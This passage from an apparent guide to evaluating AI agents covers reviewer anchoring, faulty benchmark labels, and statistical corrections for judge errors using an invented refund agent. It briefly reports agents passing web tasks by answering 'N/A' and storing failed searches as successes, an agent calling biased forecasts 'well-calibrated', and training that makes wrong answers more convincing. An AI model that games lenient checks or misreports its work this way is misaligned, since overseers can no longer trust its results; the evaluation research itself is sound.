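| Pairs on which both coders agreed | 37.5% | 22.0% to 55.7% |
| Coder B | 52.2% | 39.1% to 60.9% |
| Coder A | 63.0% | 53.3% to 69.0% |

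The second row leaves out the 42 pairs on which the coders disagreed, which are probably the hardest. Its estimate holds for the full set only if the judge does equally well on those pairs.

One of the two coders had also sorted seven descriptions of Lita into two categories and matched the first author's choice on all seven. Seven items are very few, but the contrast suggests that the problem was the question about redundant notes rather than the coder. Two notes about different events may imply the same thing about Lita's character, and the coders had no rule for deciding whether that made one redundant.

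### When reviewers see the machine's label

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. Before the blind check, one author of the calculator study had reviewed 90 traces with the automatic labels visible, and for 67 of them had confirmed all the labels in one step. The reported 100% agreement on whether the final answer was correct comes entirely from those 67 confirmations.

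On verification, the reviewer and the automatic detector agreed on 67 of 81 traces. If those 67 are the traces where the reviewer gave no separate answer to the verification question, then the reviewer overruled the detector on all 14 traces where they did give one. This would make sense if the reviewer looked closely only when a label seemed wrong. The agreement rate would then measure how many labels looked plausible at a glance, without showing whether they would pass a careful check.

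Agreement measured with the labels visible is best treated as an upper bound on the agreement reviewers would reach independently, because anchoring moves human labels towards the machine's and rarely away from them. If reviewers accept a share a of the labels unchecked, and agree with the rest at a rate A when they judge for themselves, the observed agreement is a + (1 − a)A. For example, if the invented shop's reviewers accept half of the judge's verdicts unchecked and would agree with 80% on their own, the observed agreement will be 90%. The bound can fail if reviewers distrust the judge and look for reasons to overrule it.

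Revising a detector and retesting it on the same audited traces also inflates agreement. The review by Adeniji and colleagues exposed gaps in a rule that tracks what happens to a wrong calculator result. After they improved the rule, it agreed with the human labels on whether a wrong result had mattered to the answer in all 18 traces, up from 14. They call the new agreement an upper bound because they had used the same traces to find what to fix.

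A shared draft can also inflate the agreement between two reviewers. In *Failure as a Process*, two people finalised a model's draft labels for command-line agents and reached kappas of 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label. In studies of coding agents by Liu and colleagues and by Li, Yao and colleagues, pairs of annotators located the decisive step with kappas of 0.72 to 0.77.

Clearer definitions or the draft labels may explain the higher figures. Evaluators who use draft labels should therefore report how many each person changed, and have people label some runs without a draft.

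Hiding the labels from annotators does not make up for a badly defined question. The kappa between the reviewer and the verification detector was 0.29 when the reviewer could see the labels, and 0.28 and −0.18 for the two annotators who could not.

### Errors that a reviewer misses

*Comparative Evaluation of Agent Assessment Frameworks* (Zhang, Arvin and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic evaluators on two agents that analyse supply-chain data at Amazon. For each agent, one main expert labelled 36 cases, and two colleagues helped with the ambiguous ones. After the automatic evaluators flagged problems, the reviewers changed nine labels from pass to fail.

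Five of the nine errors were database queries with a wrong filter. The queries ran normally, so nothing in the output pointed to a mistake. In the other four, an agent described forecasts as "well-calibrated" although the data showed a consistent bias. The reviewer didn't know how to interpret the measure and accepted the agent's account. A second reviewer with the same gap in knowledge would probably have accepted it too, so the two would have agreed even though both were wrong.

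The paper describes the nine as 12.5% of 72 failures, but 72 is the total number of cases. Only 33 cases failed, so the missed errors may have affected as many as 27% of the failures.

Such mistakes can make a good evaluator look poor. The best automatic evaluator flagged 34 cases, and 30 of these count as failures under the corrected labels, a precision of 88%. If it flagged all nine of the corrected cases and they contained no other failure, only 21 of its 34 flags would have been right under the original labels, a precision of 62%.

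Zhang and colleagues recognise that correcting labels after an evaluator has flagged them is partly circular. They recalculated the results without the nine cases, and precision and recall fell by only a few points. This shows how much the corrections affected the results, but it can't reveal errors that both the expert and the evaluators missed. The comparison with the human reviewer also wasn't quite fair, because the evaluator that caught the wrong filters had a rubric listing the correct ones. An expert with the same list might have caught them too.

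Reviewers can also miss an agent's mistakes when they sound convincing. Developers train language models partly on human approval, and Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that such training can make wrong answers more convincing to people. Asking reviewers whether an explanation seems sound is therefore a weak check. They need to compare its claims with the data or tool results.

### When adjudicators side with the models

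Zhang and colleagues counted changed labels as human mistakes. Whether that is right depends on why people change their minds. The reason is unclear in a similar study of hallucinations, which are statements in a model's output that its source doesn't support.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu et al., 2026) re-examined two sets of news summaries that experts had already labelled, QAGS-C and SummEval. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for hallucinations in each summary, explained their verdicts and quoted any offending passage. Two of the paper's authors then decided cases where the models and the original label did not all agree. They covered all 41 such cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

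When both models' answers differed from the original label, the adjudicators agreed with the models in 15 of 21 QAGS-C cases (71%) and 55 of 63 SummEval cases (87%). With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2%.

The original labels may have been wrong, and the models may have found errors that people overlooked. This is plausible because an adjudicator can compare a quoted passage with the article. It would also mean that several experts can miss the same error, because SummEval's labels count a summary as free of hallucinations only if all three experts gave it the top score for consistency.

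Alternatively, the models' reasons may have persuaded the adjudicators, who saw each model's reasons and quotations but only the verdict for the original label. When the adjudicators couldn't agree, a vote among five labels settled the case, and two of those labels came from the models being evaluated.

The published percentages allow a finer comparison. They show how often the adjudicators accepted a verdict from one or both models that contradicted the original label:

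| | Model claimed a hallucination | Model claimed there was none |
|---|---|---|
| QAGS-C | 16 of 17 accepted | 6 of 24 accepted |
| SummEval | 56 of 61 accepted | 22 of 39 accepted |
| Both | 72 of 78 (92%) | 28 of 63 (44%) |

The adjudicators seem to have responded to specific claims of hallucination, which came with a quotation. Simple deference to the models can't explain this pattern, since the adjudicators rejected most claims that a summary was clean. The claims of hallucination may have been correct, or the quotations may have made doubtful claims look stronger than they were. The adjudicators may also have been stricter than the original experts, because they applied their own definitions of hallucination.

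Other people would have to label the same summaries without seeing the models' arguments to distinguish these explanations. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the models' reasons and quotations can influence adjudicators. They also accepted the original label wherever both models agreed with it, so any mistake that the experts and both models shared still counts as a correct answer.

### Errors in benchmark reference labels

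Careful review by several experts doesn't guarantee a sound benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, whose tests METR compared with maintainers' judgements, began as an attempt to remove faulty tasks from an older benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems in 2024, and OpenAI kept 500 of them.

OpenAI later audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, choosing ones that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

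The 59.4% does not apply to all 500 problems, because the audit chose problems that a model kept failing, and unfair tests are one cause of such failures. The other 362 problems may contain more unfair tests, so at least 16% of the benchmark is affected. Choosing problems that a model fails is also a poor way to find tests that accept bad repairs, since a model tends to pass those. METR's maintainers found many cases where tests accepted bad repairs. An audit should therefore sample both tasks that models fail and tasks that they pass.

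OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it turned out to have similar faults. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that an OpenAI audit found serious problems, including overly strict tests, in about 30% of the 731 public tasks. The error rate may be different in the rest of the benchmark, which the figure doesn't cover.

Experts can miss a fault when two parts of a task each look correct but contradict each other. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented BenchGuard, which uses language models to compare a task's instructions, reference solution, grading program and software environment. They ran it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had checked in several rounds. It led them to 12 defects, and the benchmark's creators confirmed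 all of them. In one task, the instructions asked for a list of drugs in a chemical notation called SMILES, but the grading program looked for ordinary drug names such as Foscarnet, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

Tu and colleagues suggest that people who know the intended solution stop noticing what the instructions leave out. They didn't test this, but it would explain how several rounds of review could miss the same defect. The 12 defects are only those that someone found and confirmed, so the total may be higher.

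An agent can also match a reference label by luck. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that store lessons from earlier attempts at web tasks. Some agents answered "N/A" after an incomplete search, and the benchmark marked this correct. The agents could then save the failed search as a success and repeat it on later tasks.

Hippo normally uses a judge that also checks the agent's reasoning. When the researchers used only the benchmark's success labels, success rates fell by 1.8% to 8.5%, depending on the website, with the largest fall on the site with the most such answers. This supports their explanation, although removing the judge may have hurt the agents in other ways.

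### What makes reviewers more reliable

Rewriting an unclear question is probably the most useful step when reviewers disagree. In Li, Bahsoon and Chen's study, agreement (kappa) rose from between 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.65 after they rewrote their codebook. The comparison is imperfect because the later figure comes from different cases.

In the calculator study, 12 of the reviewer's 14 disagreements with the verification detector arose because the detector counted any repeated calculation as a check. Narrower questions could help. Instead of "Did the agent verify the result?", an evaluator could ask whether the agent repeated the calculation, whether it stated that the result was wrong, and whether it used a different number. For the invented shop, the evaluator could ask whether the agent opened the right order record before deciding, instead of whether it "checked the order". Adeniji and colleagues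 didn't test such a change, but each narrower question can be answered from the trace.

Adding reviewers helps if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But SWE-bench Verified had three reviewers for every problem and still kept faulty tests. A reviewer with different knowledge may therefore add more than another with the same background. At Amazon, someone who understood the calibration measure could have caught four of the nine missed errors.

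Showing reviewers a machine's findings after they have recorded their own labels can uncover mistakes, as it did at Amazon and in the earlier study of web-browsing agents. But reviewers may also accept false findings. The shop could measure this by mixing in findings that report invented errors in runs that several experts have confirmed as correct. If reviewers accept many of these, the shop should not count every changed label as a corrected mistake.

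Language models can also check the reference labels before anyone uses them. The best evidence comes from 50 tasks in BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Domain experts had revised 17 of these tasks without using BenchGuard, addressing 24 separate issues. Five language models running BenchGuard together identified 20 of the 24, for under $15 in total. They also reported other possible defects, each of which an expert has to check because a model's finding doesn't prove that a task is faulty. Nobody knows how many of these are false alarms.

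If reviewers still disagree, the evaluator can recalculate the main result with each reviewer's labels, as Ikeda and Ishikawa did. This shows whether the disagreement matters, though it doesn't make the labels more accurate. If the invented refund agent's error rate is 8% with one reviewer's labels and 9% with another's, the shop can probably act on either figure. If the rates are 8% and 20%, the shop has to find out which rule the reviewers are applying differently before it relies on either.

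## Estimating success rates from judge verdicts and audited samples

In practice, the shop will have a judge's verdicts on all of the invented refund agent's runs but human labels on only a few. The judge makes mistakes, so the share of runs it accepts isn't the agent's success rate. The shop can use the human labels to correct that share, to the extent that the labels are right.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

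In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes. Lee and colleagues apply it to judges. Let θ be the agent's true success rate, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The accepted runs include successful ones, which make up a share θq₁ of all runs, and failed ones, which make up a share (1 − θ)(1 − q₀). The judge's acceptance rate p is therefore:

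p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The denominator is Youden's index, J. It equals the share of successful runs that the judge accepts minus the share of failed runs that it accepts. A perfect judge has a J of 1. If J is 0, the judge accepts successful and failed runs at the same rate, and no formula can recover the success rate from its verdicts.

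Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.60 on the refund agent's runs, and accepts 91.5% of them. The corrected success rate is (0.915 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.56, or 92%. The uncorrected figure is close only because the judge's errors nearly cancel out. Wrongly accepted runs add 3.2 percentage points, and wrongly rejected ones remove 3.7.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. According to Lee and colleagues, its variance is approximately:

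[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of runs the judge has graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of failed and successful runs in a separate sample with human labels. If the judge has graded 10,000 runs and people have labelled 400 others, of which 32 failed, the margin of error is ±4.2 points, compared with ±2.7 points using the 400 human labels alone.

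So for a single version, the shop would do better to ignore the judge. But the shop can reuse the correction on later versions. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, people only need to label one set of runs. The shop can then correct the judge's verdicts on every later version, even if the success rate changes.

### When a new version changes the judge's errors

Suppose the shop now replaces the model behind the agent. The new version quotes the refund policy in every reply, which makes its wrong decisions sound better founded. The judge's specificity falls to 0.40, but the shop doesn't know this:

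| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 92% | 90% |
| Judge sensitivity | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Judge specificity | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Success rate according to the judge | 91.5% | 92.4% |
| Corrected with the old error rates | 92.0% | 93.6% |

The new version's success rate is 2 points lower than the old version's, but it appears 0.9 points higher based on the judge's verdicts. Correcting both estimated rates with the old error rates increases the apparent improvement to 1.6 points.

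Judge error whose rate depends on which agent or version produced the run is called differential error. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, shows how it affects a comparison. Let D be the true difference between the versions (new minus old), J the judge's Youden index on the old version, and δ the part of the new version's acceptance rate that comes from the change in the judge's error rates. The error in the measured difference is:

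- without correction: δ − (1 − J)D
- corrected with the old error rates: δ/J

Here the judge accepts an extra 20% of failed runs, and 10% of runs failed, so δ is 0.2 × 10, or 2 points. The uncorrected comparison is wrong by 2 + 0.44 × 2, or 2.9 points, and the corrected one by 2/0.56, or 3.6 points.

If the judge's error rates had not changed, δ would be zero, and the uncorrected difference would have the right direction but only 56% of its true size. The correction would restore it to full size. When the error rates do change, the correction also divides the effect of that change by J, which makes it larger. This does the most harm when two versions are nearly equal, because there is little shrinkage to correct.

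*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that any method that shares one set of error rates between models magnifies differences in this way. In a test on biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and sharing error rates only if the confidence interval for the difference in J includes zero, a condition he describes as necessary but not sufficient.

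In the refund example, if people labelled 400 runs of each version, only about 32 runs of one and 40 of the other would be failures. The interval for the change in J would typically run from −0.43 to +0.03, which includes zero even though the judge's specificity has fallen by a third. By then the shop would also have human labels for runs of the new version, which it could use directly.

### Evidence from successive versions of agents

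Research on this problem is very new, and most of it, including Li's study, consists of preprints from 2026. Li used three datasets:

- 35 published sets of repairs by the coding program mini-SWE-agent, each produced with a different model or configuration, for 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Automatic tests supplied the reference labels.
- Two customer-service agents, each with four runs of 155 τ-bench tasks. The final state of the database supplied the reference labels.
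- 1,106 runs by four web agents from AgentRewardBench, a collection with expert labels and verdicts from 15 automatic evaluators.

For the coding agents, Li chose 20 pairs of related versions before collecting any verdicts. Three judges assessed both versions in each pair, and Li found detectable differential error in 32 of the 60 resulting comparisons. In simulations of judges whose errors didn't depend on the agent, about 1% of comparisons met the same criterion.

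On the same issues, the judges accepted failed repairs from the more capable half of the agents more often than those from the other half, by 21 to 26 percentage points. Eight configurations of another coding program, OpenHands, later showed the same pattern, though they were tested on the same 250 issues.

Part of this pattern could come from the reference labels, because the tests reject some correct repairs. If stronger agents produce more of these, the labels would overstate the judges' errors on strong agents. Li had GPT-5.5 review 175 repairs that failed the tests but that most of the judges accepted. It disputed the test result for 41 of them, but no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. But GPT-5.5 may share the judges' mistakes, and Li's planned human review has not produced any labels yet.

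Correcting the new version with the old version's error rates made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Differential error explains only part of this increase. The correction also magnified random variation, because the three judges had a typical J of only 0.19 to 0.38. In simulations without differential error, the correction still increased the average error by a factor of 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data. The size of the increase also depends heavily on the judge. For a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, which became unavailable partway through the study, the correction raised the error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points on the runs it had assessed.

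The customer-service agents show how an agent's habits can change a judge's errors. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but 17.8 points higher according to GPT-6 Sol's verdicts. The τ-bench policy tells agents not to send a message and call a tool in the same turn. Claude broke this rule an average of about seven times per successful retail conversation, and GPT-4o about once in every two successful conversations. The database labels don't depend on this rule, but GPT-6 Sol cited it in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's.

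GPT-6 Sol applied a stricter standard than the reference labels, and a shop that cares about every policy rule might prefer that standard. So the shop must decide what counts as success before it can say a judge is wrong.

Judge sensitivity may also depend on trace length. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* cites an earlier analysis of three AgentRewardBench judges, which it did not rerun. The judges' sensitivity was 84% to 88% on the shortest third of traces and 18% to 48% on the longest third. A new agent that takes more steps could therefore appear to fail more often. Long traces may also come from harder tasks, so length itself may not cause the lower sensitivity.

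Li tested another plausible explanation, that the agent's final message summarizing its work persuades the judge. The judges assessed the same repairs with and without this message. Adding it changed the acceptance rate of failed repairs by at most 1.5 points on average, and chance could explain those changes.

### Auditing the new version's own runs

The shop can avoid relying on old error rates by having people label a random sample of the new version's runs. Suppose that the judge has read 10,000 of these runs and people label 400 of them:

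| | Human label: successful | Human label: failed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 346 | 24 |
| Judge rejects | 14 | 16 |

In the audited sample, the judge wrongly accepted 24 runs and wrongly rejected 14, so it accepted 10 too many overall, or 2.5% of the sample. Subtracting this from its 92.4% acceptance rate on all 10,000 runs gives an estimated success rate of 89.9%.

This method, called prediction-powered inference (PPI), works because the random sample measures the judge's average error on the new version's own runs. The margin of error is calculated by counting each wrongful acceptance as −1, each wrongful rejection as +1 and every other run as 0. The variance of these values is 38/400 − 0.025², or 0.094, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.094/400), or 3.0 points.

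Human auditors labeled 360 of 400 runs as successes, which alone gives an estimate of 90.0% ± 2.9 points. Adding the judge's verdicts on another 9,600 runs makes the estimate slightly less precise. The judge was wrong about 38 of the audited runs, so correcting for its errors adds about as much random variation as counting the 40 failures directly.

An improved version called PPI++ gives the judge only as much weight as it deserves. Fiedler writes it as:

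θ̂ = Y + λ(p_all − p_audit)

Y is the success rate in the audited sample according to the human labels, and p_all and p_audit are the judge's acceptance rates on all runs and on the audited runs. Setting the weight λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves the judge out. The best weight is approximately the covariance of the human labels and the judge's verdicts divided by the variance of the verdicts, which is about 0.47 here.

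The estimate is then 90.0% ± 2.7 points, as precise as one from about 480 human labels alone. The best weighting multiplies the effective number of labels by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Here ρ is 0.41, so that number rises by about a fifth.

The audit gives an interval of about 87% to 93% for the new version's success rate. This excludes the 93.6% estimate based on the old error rates, but includes the old version's 92% success rate, so the audit doesn't establish that the new version is worse.

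### Auditing some runs more often than others

The shop may want people to read a larger share of the runs the judge rejected, since these contain many of its mistakes. Suppose people label 200 of the 9,240 accepted runs and 200 of the 760 rejected ones, and find 13 failures among the accepted runs and 95 successes among the rejected ones. In this combined sample, people count 70.5% of the runs as successes, while the judge accepts 50%. Adding that difference of 20.5 percentage points to the judge's overall acceptance rate of 92.4%, as in a simple random sample, would give an impossible success rate of 113%.

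Inverse-probability weighting solves this by dividing each correction by the run's chance of selection. As in the stratified audit, each run then counts for all the runs it represents, 46.2 for an accepted run and 3.8 for a rejected one:

- failures among the accepted runs: 13 × 46.2 = 601
- successes among the rejected runs: 95 × 3.8 = 361
- estimated successes: 9,240 − 601 + 361 = 9,000, or 90%

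*Transport-Safe Evaluation* recommends making a run's chance of being audited proportional to the uncertainty about its label, measured by the label's standard deviation. Here, people would label about 343 accepted and 57 rejected runs, for a margin of ±2.6 points, compared with ±3.2 points for equal samples.

The general formula, augmented inverse-probability weighting, can also use information such as trace length:

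θ̂ = (1/n) Σ [mᵢ + (Rᵢ/φᵢ)(yᵢ − mᵢ)]

For each run i, mᵢ is the predicted probability of success, calculated without using that run's human label. Rᵢ is 1 if people audited the run and 0 otherwise, φᵢ is the run's chance of being selected for audit, and yᵢ is its human label. Poor predictions widen the interval but don't bias the estimate.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation* tested the formula on a simulated benchmark of four agents, in which the judge's errors depended on the trace. Using the same pair of error rates to correct every agent's results produced biases of up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 simulations. With a random audit, the bias stayed below 0.3 points, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate about 94% to 95% of the time. Because the simulation had this dependence built in, the results show how much it can distort estimates but not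 how common it is.

An evaluator could instead measure the judge's error rates separately for each type of trace, but this takes many labels. In another simulation, the researchers divided traces into 48 types by length, kind of task and number of tool calls. With 600 labelled runs, the types with enough labels covered only 21% of the runs they wanted to assess. Even with 4,800 labels, the average error was 7.7 points, compared with about 2 points when people audited a random 12% of the runs.

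### Comparing two versions directly

To find out which version is better, the shop should have both decide the same requests, audit both decisions on a random sample of them, and take the difference between the two human labels for each sampled request. Many requests are easy or hard for both versions, and taking the difference removes this shared variation.

Comparing two versions on the same requests also leaves the judge with less to contribute. Only requests on which one version succeeds and the other fails reveal a difference, and the judge has to recognise which version succeeded. In Li's simulated audits of 80 coding tasks, where test results stood in for human labels, those labels alone gave an interval 14.9 points wide. PPI++ narrowed it by 5%, to 14.2 points, while ordinary PPI widened it to 19.8. On AgentRewardBench, PPI++ narrowed the interval by 13%.

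Detecting a small difference in success rates therefore takes many labels. Suppose the two versions of the refund agent get different results on 10% of requests and their success rates differ by 2 points. By a standard formula that Li also uses, the shop would have to audit both versions' decisions on about 1,950 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the audit would cost more than a 2-point difference is worth to the shop, it can reasonably report that it can't tell the versions apart.

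Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, found the same weakness in close comparisons between customer-service agents. They ranked 25 agents on τ²-bench by a judge's scores and by the benchmark's success labels, and the two rankings correlated at 0.94. But when two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 points, the judge scored the less successful agent higher in 31% of pairs (95% interval 12% to 50%), compared with under 1% of the other pairs. In some close pairs, the benchmark's own order may be due to chance.

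Averaging the scores of four judges left the error rate at 31%, because the judges tended to misorder the same pairs. Declining to rank pairs when the judge's scores were too close reduced the error rate to 15% among the remaining pairs.

Differential error can also distort an experiment with counterfactual prompts, because editing a prompt may change how accurately the judge scores the answer. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked models about invented films, cities and scientists, and varied the follow-up prompt. An automatic scorer identified unsupported claims with an overall F1 of 0.92, but its false-positive rate ranged from 3% to 33% depending on the prompt.

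On 300 matched cases, expressing confidence in the model's knowledge increased unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt, according to the scorer. The increase measured by a more careful rater was only 2.3 points, which chance could explain. For another pair of prompts, Crayton corrected each prompt's result with error rates specific to that prompt. With only 48 labelled answers per prompt, the resulting interval, from −15 to +20 points, was too wide to use. The careful rater and the second rater that checked it were both language models, so the study shows that automatic raters disagree but not which is right.

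The refund experiment with claimed delivery dates avoids this problem because it measures the agent's decision, which needs no judge. If the shop instead used a judge to measure whether a claimed date makes the agent's explanations worse, it would have to audit answers to both versions of the prompt.

### Checking the results repeatedly

An ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a single look at the results. *Transport-Safe Evaluation* simulated 200 audits and recalculated the interval after each of up to 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true rate after every run in only 53.5% of the audits.

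Anytime-valid intervals, also called confidence sequences, remain valid however often the evaluator checks the results. They work as if each possible success rate had its own gambler. Each gambler starts with $1 and bets on the audit results at odds that would be fair if that rate were the true one. The gambler assigned to the true rate has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The evaluator therefore discards every rate whose gambler has reached $20, and the remaining rates form a 95% interval.

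In 99.5% of the simulated audits, this interval contained the true rate at every look. It was wider than the ordinary interval, so an evaluator who can fix the sample size in advance is better off doing that and using the ordinary one. The guarantee holds only if the agent stays the same and the tasks are drawn independently. If the shop updates the agent halfway through, it has to start a new sequence.

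### Tasks that are not independent

All these margins of error assume that the runs are independent. Four runs of the same refund request aren't, because if the request is difficult, several of them will probably fail. With m runs per request and a correlation r between their outcomes, the effective number of runs is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. If r is 0.5, four runs of each of 100 requests give only as much information as 160 independent runs.

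Different tasks can also be related, for example when they come from the same software project. *Transport-Safe Evaluation* simulated eight equally good agents on 40 projects with ten tasks each. In 19% of simulations, treating the tasks as independent led to at least one false finding that one agent was better than another. Treating each project as one unit reduced this to 3.5%.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses a permutation test to account for repeated runs. The study compared agents with and without checks meant to stop them acting too early, and ran each task three times under each condition. For each task, the researchers calculated the difference in successes between the conditions. They reversed the signs of these differences at random 20,000 times to see how large a total could arise by chance. The three runs of a task change sign together, so the test doesn't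 count them as separate evidence. The shop could use this test to compare its two versions, with one difference per request.

### Ranking several agents

A leaderboard gives each agent a single rank even when the data can't distinguish it from the agents ranked next to it. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) found that Claude ranks first on AgentRewardBench under expert labels, but GPT-4o ranks first under labels from a GPT-4o-mini judge. According to Li, the two agents' success rates under expert labels differ by only 1.7 points, so neither order is well established.

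A rank set instead lists every rank an agent could plausibly have. The evaluator compares every pair of agents, using a method that limits the chance of making even one false claim about which is better. Among K agents, an agent's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of agents shown to be better, and its worst is K minus the number shown to be worse. If two of five agents are shown to be better than the shop's agent and one is shown to be worse, its rank set contains 3 and 4.

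Both versions of the refund agent would probably have a rank set of 1 to 2. This is less satisfying than a clear winner, but it wouldn't lead the shop to replace the better version with the worse one.

### When a judge still helps

A judge saves many human labels when its verdicts closely match human verdicts. At a correlation of 0.9, the best weighting makes each human label as informative as about five labels without a judge, compared with 1.2 for the invented judge. Judges also help more with estimating one agent's success rate than with comparing two agents. On AgentRewardBench, Li estimated that judges could increase the effective number of labels by 64% for a single success rate and by 30% for the difference between two.

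Detecting a large difference between agents takes less precision. In *GAUGE*, the judge separated deliberately crippled agents from working ones without a mistake. The shop could therefore use a judge to block a new version that is obviously broken, and pay for an audit when the versions seem to perform similarly.

The judge needs the right evidence. When Bodhwani and colleagues gave it the full trace and the customer's goal, 20% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40% of all conversations. A judge that rated only how satisfied the customer would feel did little better than chance at recognising success. Three people who rated satisfaction did no better. Of the 40 conversations they found satisfying, 23 had failed, about the same share as in their whole sample. An audit that asked reviewers about satisfaction would therefore correct the judge towards satisfaction instead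 of success.

Old labels can still help assess individual runs. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* used labelled runs of some agents to convert automatic verdicts on another agent's runs into probabilities of success. These probabilities predicted the expert labels better than the raw verdicts did in all eight tests. Li, however, found that reusing error rates on the same benchmark increased the average error in comparisons from 4.3 to 6.7 points. These results are compatible, because a small bias shared by all predictions for one agent barely affects their individual accuracy but shifts the agent's estimated success rate. The shop could use such probabilities to decide which refunds a person should check first, and a fresh random audit to decide which version to keep.

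## What an evaluation report should contain

The shop in the invented example has several figures close to 92%. The old version of its refund agent agreed with the reference on 92% of the test requests, and people judged 92% of a separate sample of its runs successful. The judge accepted 92.4% of the new version's runs, although only about 90% were successes. Someone who reads "92%" in a summary can't tell which of these the shop means, so the shop has to explain what each figure measures and how it was obtained.

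### The contents, item by item

1. The exact version of the agent, including its model, instructions, tools and settings, and the dates of the test. A result holds only for that combination. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* found that changes to websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, which lowered one agent's score on them by 28 percentage points. Without these details, readers will apply an old result to whatever version they use now.
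2. The population of tasks and every exclusion. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, had 12 AI systems answer German law exams. They excluded answers that were still malformed or very short after a limited number of retries, and generated 1,072 answers again because the originals had hit a length limit. If they hadn't disclosed this, readers would assume that every system had finished every exam on its first attempt.
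3. The number of runs per task. Nagl and colleagues used one answer per task, so their scores describe a single attempt. Readers easily mistake one success for proof that an agent succeeds every time.
4. The source of the reference labels: who produced them, from what evidence, and who checked them. Otherwise readers will count every mismatch as the agent's mistake, including those where the label is wrong.
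5. The full table of agreements and errors, with the score of a program that always gives the most common answer. Readers who see only the overall rate can't tell which way the agent errs, and may credit it with a score that takes no skill.
6. Results by type of case, with denominators. An error rate of 75% could mean 3 of 4 requests or 36 of 48. The 95% interval is 30% to 95% in the first case and 61% to 85% in the second.
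7. Error categories, with their definitions, their counts and the agreement between raters on each one. Readers need the definition to know what a label such as "policy error" covers, and without it they may take a common category for a cause.
8. Every counterfactual edit the evaluator tried, with its baseline. An evaluator who tests many edits will probably find at least one that seems to matter purely by chance, and readers who see only that edit will mistake luck for a discovery.
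9. How the evaluator chose the audited runs, what it hid from the reviewers, who they were and how often they disagreed. In *BenGER*, three people graded each of 45 answers without knowing where it came from. The person who had written the task also graded it, but Nagl and colleagues left those grades out of the agreement figures because the writer knew the intended solution. The phrase "checked by humans" alone would make a careless audit sound as good as a careful one.
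10. Confidence intervals and the method behind them. For sets of 15 tasks, Nagl and colleagues used a bootstrap, which redraws the results at random many times to see how much the average varies. For larger sets they used a standard formula. Readers need to know the method because an interval that treats repeated runs of one request as independent is too narrow, and makes small differences look real.
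11. What the evaluator planned in advance and what it changed later. Nagl and colleagues disclose that they replaced their main judge, graded every answer again and reached the same conclusions about the broad classes of system. Without such a record, readers can't distinguish a confirmed prediction from a pattern that someone noticed afterwards.

### A model report

Here is a one-page report on the invented refund agent. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

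| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Original model; order, policy and payment tools; settings attached | Replacement model; same tools; settings attached |
| Test set | 1,000 requests, one run each, no exclusions | Not run |
| Reference labels | Correct decisions that the shop already knew | None |
| Agreement with reference | 920 of 1,000, or 92% (90% to 94%); kappa 0.46 | Not measured |
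| Program that approves everything | 900 of 1,000, or 90% | Not measured |
| Correct decisions | 880 approvals, 40 denials | Not measured |
| Wrongful approvals | 60 of 100 invalid requests (50% to 69%) | Not measured |
| Wrongful denials | 20 of 900 valid requests (1.4% to 3.4%) | Not measured |
| Errors when the stated date contradicts the record | Test: 36 of 48. Later audit: 70 of 100 (60% to 78%) | Not measured |
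| Errors on other requests | Test: 44 of 952. Later audit: 5 of 100 (2% to 11%) | Not measured |
| Error categories | One cluster of 36 errors; other 44 unsorted; no rater agreement | Not sorted |
| Edit: add a claimed date | Flips 74 of 200 decisions; irrelevant sentence flips 22. Difference 26 points (18 to 34) | Not tested |
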